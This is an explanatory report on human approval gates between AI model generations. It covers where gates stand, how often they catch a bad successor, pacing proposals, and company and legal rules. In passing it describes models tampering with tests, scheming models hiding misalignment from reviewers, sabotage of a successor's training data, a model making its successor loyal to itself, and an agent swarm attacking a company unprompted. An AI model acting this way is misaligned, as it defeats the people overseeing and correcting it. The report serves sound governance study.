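# Human sign-off gates between successive AI model generations

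## What is a sign-off gate between AI model generations?

A sign-off gate is a point in an AI model's development that the model may not pass until named people approve it. This report covers gates between generations, where an existing model has helped train a successor that is meant to take over its work, including building the model after that. Reviewers assess the evidence and then approve or refuse the successor. They mainly want to block a misaligned successor, one disposed to pursue ends or use means that its developers did not intend and would reject.

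Sign-off gates matter now because AI companies have begun to use their models to build the next ones. If a model writes the code that trains its successor, or grades the successor's answers, a fault in the old model can end up in the new one without anyone putting it there. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. People who call for human approval between generations want to keep humans involved in this process.

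### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer first pretrains the network by running an enormous body of text and other data through it while a training program adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of what comes next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on a large cluster of chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is a poor assistant.

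The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a person or another AI model. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can also reward behaviour the developers did not want, as when a model earns points by tampering with the tests and so learns to do it again.

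The developer saves versions of the model, called snapshots, during and after training. A "finished" model is a snapshot that somebody chose, and training can resume from it the next day, so an approval has to specify exactly which snapshot it covers.

The company normally gives the chosen snapshot to its own staff, a step called internal deployment, before releasing it to customers. Some models are never released to customers. Much of the internal use is through agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own with a code editor, a command line and other tools. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses the risks of AI systems, studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

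### Where a gate can stand

A company can place a gate before the training run. The successor does not exist yet, so reviewers can assess only the planned data, rewards and computing budget, and the record of the model that will help build it. A refusal at this stage wastes the fewest resources, because the company has not yet used the computing time.

At a gate before internal deployment, reviewers can test a snapshot of the model that staff have not yet started using. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview took place at this point. A gate before research work is narrower. Staff may already use the successor for other things, but it may not write training code, design experiments, or produce and grade data for the next model until reviewers agree. This gate is probably the hardest to enforce, because an engineer with a capable assistant will tend to use it on whatever code is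 open. The gate before release is the most familiar, and it protects customers and the public.

A gate at release may be enough for a model that only answers customers' questions, but it comes too late for a model that builds its own successor. Suppose training ends in July, release is due in October, and in between staff have the model write training code and prepare data for the next generation. If the reviewers then refuse to sign off, customers never see the model, but its work remains in the company's codebase and in the next model. Undoing that would mean finding and redoing every contribution.

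The dates are close to real ones. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR found three unreleased models inside Anthropic, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. It adds that staff were already reporting large productivity gains from the most capable of them. METR's *Updates* page lists a much earlier post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), on why testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing the risk.

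### How much of the building AI already does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. In its August risk report, the company put Claude's share at a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

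Writing code is only part of research, and it is uncertain how much additional code increases research output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, and assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Colleagues at METR disagree. He also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

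Anthropic published a more direct measure in September 2026. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

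All of these figures come from the companies themselves. The most thorough outside examination is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, internal surveys and counts of code changes, and held about 15 interviews. The commentator thezvi quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

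METR's central estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

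METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the argument that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but do not explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the present speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom contributes on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon contribute more.

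In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with it as without it. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. METR's *Featured Research* page describes a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answer was a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR doubts this lower estimate too.

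The philosopher Toby Ord objects to the study, pointing out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run and that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. If one allows for that jump, the test scores show that progress sped up by a factor of only about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were never METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. Rodriguez reports both positions and also notes that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller against rival companies' models than against its own past models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

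Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, counters that although training compute may not explain the acceleration, agents that write code and analyse experiments also use computing power, and companies have enormously expanded that use. He also suspects that human researchers usually specify the "well-specified tasks". He therefore distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input to its own improvement (as iron tools were to ironmaking), from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor autonomously. He finds ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion. The difference matters for sign-off gates because people who still specify the tasks have many chances to notice that something is wrong, whereas under strong recursion the gate might be their only chance.

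METR concedes that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Acceleration also has other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration across the field on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

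The most serious weakness is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders must take the 80% largely on trust. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary and as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. METR's own team also had some disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

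The factor of two is therefore uncertain, and the share due to AI is even more uncertain. But none of the objections changes the fact that Claude does much of the work on the next Claude, which is enough to make the gates before internal deployment and before research work important.

### The parts of a gate

A gate needs a trigger, which can be a measurement or an event. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, formerly used a binary trigger. Past a certain threshold, the company would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company has since replaced this with more flexible responses.

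The policy still sets a measured threshold, which is met when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 Anthropic judged itself to be below that threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. A few days before METR published, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to disclose that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It added that it had not always recognised past accelerations immediately and might miss future ones, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. At that stage it had not found that any current model met the threshold. Rodriguez writes that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a later filing, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

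A trigger that depends on an estimated growth rate can fire months late, or while people are still arguing about confidence intervals. An event, such as a request to deploy a snapshot internally, is easier to recognise. However, if every such snapshot must pass the gate, reviewers will have far more of them to examine.

The next part of a gate is the evidence, and a long report can contain very little of it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, but METR found that the survey showed little about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are known to be poor judges of their own gains from AI.

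A sign-off gate needs a named decision-maker, because nobody can hold an unnamed committee to account. At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer is McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions.

The decider also needs the power to refuse. If management can override a refusal, the reviewers have only given advice. Management can be under great pressure to override one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop" and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. One executive, explaining the end of the old pause commitment, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

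Finally, a gate needs a rule for what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. The company has to settle before the first review begins whether the successor will then wait or go ahead. A missed deadline is plausible, since METR's study took 11 weeks and Anthropic finished training two more models in roughly that time. If silence counts as approval, the successor goes ahead whether the review is unfinished or was never started.

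### The gate as a test

A gate sorts successors in the way that a medical test sorts patients, and it can go wrong in two directions. The catch rate is the share of unacceptable successors that it stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable successors that it also stops. What a company wants to know after an approval is a different quantity: how likely it is that the approved successor is unacceptable all the same. Write *b* for the share of unacceptable successors before review, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives

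P(unacceptable, given approval) = *b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose 100 of 1,000 successors are unacceptable. The table compares two hypothetical gates, one that catches 60% of the unacceptable successors and one that catches 10%. Both gates also stop 5% of the acceptable ones.

| | No gate | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable successors approved | 100 | 40 | 90 |
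| Acceptable successors approved | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Unacceptable share of those approved | 10% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Unacceptable share of those refused | – | 57% | 18% |

Approval by the better gate cuts the risk by more than half, from 10% to 40/895 (about 4.5%). Approval by the worse gate lowers it only to 90/945 (about 9.5%), so the company learns almost nothing from it. If the catch rate fell to 5%, equal to the false-alarm rate, the reviewers' decisions would be no better than chance. A low catch rate also makes refusals less informative. At 10%, more than four in five refusals block an acceptable successor, and managers who notice this will start to overrule them.

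The two gates look much alike to a company using them. Both approve around nine in ten successors, and an unacceptable successor that is approved looks exactly like an acceptable one at the time. The company therefore cannot work out the catch rate from its approval record. It would have to test the gate on successors with known faults, such as faults it planted.

The errors also add up over generations. If each approved successor has a 4.5% chance of being unacceptable, the chance of at least one among five in a row is about 20%; at 9.5% it is about 39%. This calculation treats the generations as independent, which makes the gate look more effective than it is. An unacceptable successor that gets through helps build the next candidate, and may raise the 10% starting risk for the next review.

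## Who has proposed such gates, and what would they hold back?

In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed that AI must never "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, treat this as a standard that AI companies now find hard to meet.

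The sentence has no threshold, so it covers small improvements as well as large ones. It also requires both approval and assistance from people. Assistance means that people still do part of the work, so a fully automated research loop would break the rule even if a manager had signed it off. But the sentence doesn't specify who must approve or what they must know. A company could claim to comply if an engineer accepted each code change without reading it. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless and want independent auditors to question the people responsible.

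Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, proposed a more detailed gate for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They feared that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, in its AI research, where the model could gather access and resources unnoticed. They therefore placed the gate before internal deployment. The company would first test a highly advanced system for scheming and check that it could control a system that schemed. A new board and a new technical team would oversee the decision. Before internal use began, the company would give government agencies a description of the system and its safety measures. Staff would then get access in tiers, according to need.

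They based this approach on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, which also combine risk evaluation with limits on who inside the organisation may handle the material. But they addressed their recommendations to companies, so a company would set up the board that might refuse it permission.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a single national or joint project require more oversight as AI accelerates its research. The project's board would also approve red lines on how much authority AI systems may hold.

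### From single models to the pace of the field

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. Most proposals since then would slow the arrival of successor models, whether or not anyone suspects a problem with a particular one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted the word in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Under his plan, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators working inside the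 companies would confirm that they had. Bodkin and colleagues list "capability checkpoints" among his proposals. Such a checkpoint requires the developer to stop and check a model when it reaches a certain level of ability, regardless of the date or the model's purpose.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) named five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

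In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue, which would put the gate inside training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A gate at this stage could stop a fault, such as a habit of cheating the grader, while the model is still acquiring it. But the reviewers would be judging a model that changes again as soon as the run resumes.

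The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, criticises "pacing" as vague enough to cover almost any policy and proposes a conditional version. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would draw up guidelines now, with advice from companies and outside evaluators. The guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk from AI systems that do AI research, and specify how much human oversight such research needs. If a company's work crossed a threshold, nothing would stop automatically, but officials would consider moving computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work, society's defences or serving customers.

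The Institute for Progress does not think automation justifies such measures yet. It argues for agreeing on thresholds early because much of the disagreement over pacing comes from different forecasts. Someone who expects AI research to speed up only modestly can accept a rule that applies only in an intelligence explosion, because they expect it never to apply.

The most specific numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a tentative set of options that the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published in August 2026. The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. Another would have each company use at least 70% of its computing power to run existing models for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety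 research and most of its code, so a company that slipped other work into the safety share would be funding research its rivals could use.

As an alternative to the compute limits, the group suggests allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In the long run, the group would prefer a cap on risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause a catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would set the maximum allowed chance.

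The group's worked example allows each of three companies an average 1% monthly risk of an irreversible AI takeover. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover within 17 months is 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%. The AI Futures Project calls the threshold enormously high and contrasts it with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose the 1% figure because it assumed a 75% risk at full speed and did not think the United States could go much slower alone without falling behind China.

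The group's larger scheme, Plan A, removes that constraint through a treaty. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the plan, describes how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would inspect each other's data centres and raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at the level of top human experts and use those systems for about ten years to work on alignment. During that time the systems would stay in secured data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. The plan would rely on these safeguards more than on human approval.

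If the alignment work failed, the pause could continue indefinitely, so it would never lapse just because time had passed. The group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

The proposals since the Beijing statement compare as follows.

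| Proposal | Trigger | What waits | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Planned internal use | Staff access to the model | Company, under its oversight board | Tests for scheming and of controls |
| Amodei | A set level of capability | Further gains in capability | Company, with outside evaluators; later also governments | State of alignment and safeguards |
| OpenAI | A frontier reinforcement learning run | The rest of the run | Whoever must accept the safety case | The safety case |
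| Institute for Progress | A risk threshold | Resources for the riskiest automated research | US government with companies | Measures of automation and risk |
| AI Futures Project, compute limits | A start date set by government | Capabilities research beyond about 5% of compute | Government; auditors check | Records of compute use |
| AI Futures Project, lag | Use of a model for AI research | Models under nine months old | Government sets the rule; auditors check | Date on which training ended |
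| AI Futures Project, risk ceiling | Estimated risk above the maximum | Whatever creates the excess risk | Government, using assessors' estimates | Forecasts based on inside access |
| Plan A | A shared capability ceiling | More capable models | US and Chinese governments | Mutual inspection and open research |

### What happens if the reviewers are wrong

Suppose a successor is misaligned and hides it well enough to convince its reviewers. If their judgement is the only safeguard, then as soon as they approve the successor, it starts building the next model with as much computing power as the company is willing to provide.

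A nine-month lag would hold this successor back along with all the others. Its catch rate and false-alarm rate would both be 100% for nine months and then zero, so it would not separate good successors from bad ones. It would give faults time to appear, perhaps when customers use the model, since companies would probably release a model before they could use it for research. It would also limit how quickly errors could accumulate, because five successors in a row would take at least 45 months if each had to wait nine months before helping to build the next.

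How much a lag holds researchers back depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *T* months. A nine-month-old model can then manage tasks 2^(−9/*T*) times as long as the newest model can, so researchers have to make do with half the frontier task length if *T* is nine months and an eighth if it is three. The AI Futures Project counts the smaller effect under slow progress in the rule's favour, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would expect to lose little by accepting the rule.

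A compute cap would let the misaligned successor begin work at once, but with fewer chips. This would slow any research that depends on large experiments. It may do little against sabotage, since altering a small part of the next model's training data need not take much compute. A percentage cap also loosens as a company's total compute grows. If a company cuts capabilities research from 50% of its compute to 5%, that research will be using as much compute as before once the company's total has grown tenfold.

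Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and suspect a sound successor. They may then block it permanently and lose any safety research it could have done. A lag would delay its use by nine months, while a compute cap would allow it to start immediately with a small amount of compute.

Fixed limits work worst when reviewers find a real problem. If staff catch a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the lag alone would still allow that model to be used in research after nine months, and the cap would let it keep working. The AI Futures Project points out that the company should withdraw such a model until it has a remedy. Only a rule that includes judgement can require that. The group also admits that a constant compute percentage provides most of its extra time early on, when models are relatively weak, although that time would be more useful later.

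A gate based on assessors' judgement is easier to corrupt than one based on the date training ended. Companies will press assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use vague risk estimates to punish a company it dislikes. A date is harder to dispute, but auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and companies could get around a compute cap by having an outside firm generate training data.

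A lag and a review would work better together than separately. Reviewers who examined a successor after nine months of public use would have a record of its behaviour that no test before deployment could provide. If they still missed the fault, the company would at least have gained the nine months.

It is also hard to define a threshold for strict limits and to tell when it has been reached. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line for it. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it stands for. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a list of open questions about a possible agreement between companies, includes the question of how anyone would know that the condition for stopping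 had been met. The AI Futures Project would begin strict limits at about the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members give median forecasts for that point ranging from 2027 to 2030, and disagree about whether strict limits should start now.

### Who should decide

A company that judges its own next model has a financial stake in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself because Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei also wants legislation, but he argues for voluntary standards because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). thezvi, in *On Dario’s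 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the example Anthropic hopes to set is worth following, because he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate".

The companies also mean different things when they agree to slow down. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but said that research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This gate would apply only at release, so companies could still use an unreleased model to build its successor.

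Governments could impose an earlier gate, but the two that matter most, the United States and China, reacted badly to the slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

An official reviewer may also lack the power to refuse approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. How much such a gate constrains developers depends on how many evaluators CAISI can hire. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

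### The case for letting AI build AI

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, would restrict much less than most of these proposals would. He supports laws around the world against strong recursion, in which AI plans and builds its own successor with little practical human oversight. He thinks no technical progress is worth giving up human control. But he would not ban weak recursion, in which AI is an input to better AI, because he regards it as the normal course of technology.

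He concedes that weak recursion could make AI considerably more dangerous within about a year, and he favours audits, incident reports and evaluators inside the companies. He objects to a ban because the abilities that make a model dangerous in biology or chemistry can also produce medicines and materials. He also argues that AI companies depend on AI for safety, using it to monitor agents, secure their networks and study how models work.

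The last point is a reason against a strict lag, which would also keep the newest models out of safety research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Reviewers deciding case by case could approve a model for monitoring but not for writing training code.

Ball's line between weak and strong recursion is hard to locate in practice. Anthropic counts a model as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues observe that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. Ball could class such work as weak recursion because a human chose the task, but he also insists on human control "not just in name but in actual fact". If AI takes over research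 one task at a time, strong recursion may not begin on any particular day. Somebody would have to judge when it had begun, so Ball's narrower law would need reviewers too.

Lu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) and the company Recursive are pursuing full automation of AI research. The argument for it is that discoveries would no longer wait for scarce human researchers, and that requiring a person to approve every step would bring that wait back. Delay would also postpone the benefits, which could include new medicines and better safety methods. Alexander supports Plan A but takes this concern seriously. He writes that holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, with preventable poverty and mass death as the mildest results.

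The Institute for Progress replies that limiting the riskiest automated research would still leave room for much faster progress than today's. Kokotajlo's reply, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, is that a capable model might recognise its own misalignment and hide it from tests until it no longer needed to. Researchers then could not rely on finding the fault and fixing it afterwards. This is a good answer where a failure would be both hidden and irreversible, but a much weaker one where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. The case for automation is strong in that second situation.

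Foreign competition also limits how long an American gate can hold a successor back. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. Unless China adopted similar rules, an American slowdown could therefore gain about a year at most.

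## What do company policies and laws require today, and who can refuse?

Neither the main US state laws on frontier AI nor the European Union's rules require a company to get outside approval before its own staff use a new model. Most existing obligations are duties to assess or to disclose. Under a duty to assess, a company must examine a model's risks but may go ahead whatever it finds. Under a duty to disclose, it must tell the public or an official what it found, sometimes months later. Only a duty to obtain approval creates a sign-off gate, because the company must wait for a decision before going ahead. Where such a duty covers internal use, companies have imposed it on themselves, and their own executives give the approval.

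### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic used to promise to pause training and deployment of dangerous models, as well as assess them. It last set out that pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

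Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal model that Anthropic believes could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research always meet this test. Anthropic says it worries that a model used throughout an AI company could manipulate its successors' training and the evidence about their safety.

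Anthropic can assess a model after staff have started using it. If a riskier internal model appears between Risk Reports, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model is riskier, but the policy sets no deadline for that determination. For example, if staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic determines on 1 April that it is riskier, the analysis is due on 1 May, after two months of use. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to deploy the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

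Anthropic reviews some models before its staff can use them, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on this process. The report also disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't generally require such a review before internal use. It also lets the company depart from the precautions described in a Risk Report as long as it reports noteworthy changes, so Anthropic could probably shorten the review without breaking the policy.

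At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment that depends on it may proceed. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

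The two executives cannot approve the report alone in one situation. The board and the trust must also approve it if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, but a major part of its reason for going ahead is that its own models add relatively little to that risk.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two scenarios, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Rodriguez's account of Anthropic's later stock-market filing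 suggests that the company now considers the threshold met, so these promises may already apply.

Anthropic has not promised any delay in the case between these two scenarios, where a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It writes that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. In its notes on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) made explicit that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, which permits it to refuse a model but does not oblige it to.

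Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, is more forgiving in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* because it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. But it worries that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

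### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers models meant for release, and agents that only OpenAI's staff will use if those agents substantially advance the frontier of capability. It defines two levels of danger, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one.

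OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This is close to a gate between generations, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached Critical.

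At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let the board's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release. The committee's power to refuse under these commitments covers only release.

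The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is more explicit about internal use. Once a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, the company normally reviews a safety case before releasing the model externally. For models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research, the framework extends this review to large-scale internal deployment. A corporate governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate. Depending on how the company defines "large-scale", the review might not cover a small team of researchers who give a model a great deal of influence over its successor.

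### What the laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these voluntary practices compulsory. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model extensively inside the company. It must also cover the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight.

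These developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The office cannot approve or reject a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which could include breaking a promise in the published framework. A company that promised in its framework to review every model before internal use would therefore make a voluntary gate a legal duty. It could still remove the promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

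New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition was the provision most like a power to refuse, but the governor negotiated amendments that replaced it with transparency duties modelled largely on California's, along with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

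The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has stronger wording. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They have to assess those risks throughout development, so the duty can arise before release. But the company makes the determination itself, and it reports to the EU's AI Office when it puts the model on the market. The AI Office can later restrict the model or have it withdrawn. Its authority over a model that never leaves the company is much less certain, because the AI Act mainly regulates models placed on the market.

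In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to make a company hold a model back.

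The US standards agency NIST also has a voluntary framework, which advises organisations to stop development safely if a system poses unacceptable risk. The National Law Review points out that such frameworks assume a person can observe a system and intervene in time, which may not be true if the current model makes the main decisions about the next one.

| Rule | Duty to assess internal use | Duty to disclose | Approval before internal use |
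|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | For models it judges riskier | Public report, possibly after use begins | Not generally required; executives approve the Risk Report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | For agents that advance the frontier | Mainly at release | Chief executive; the board can reverse |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | For models that could transform AI research | Mainly at release | Corporate governance body, for large-scale use |
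| California SB 53 | As part of the company's framework | Regular summaries to the state | None from outside the company |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Largely as in California, with faster incident reports | None from outside the company |
| EU Code of Practice | Throughout development | Report to the AI Office at market release | The company itself must accept the risk |

### An outside review without a veto

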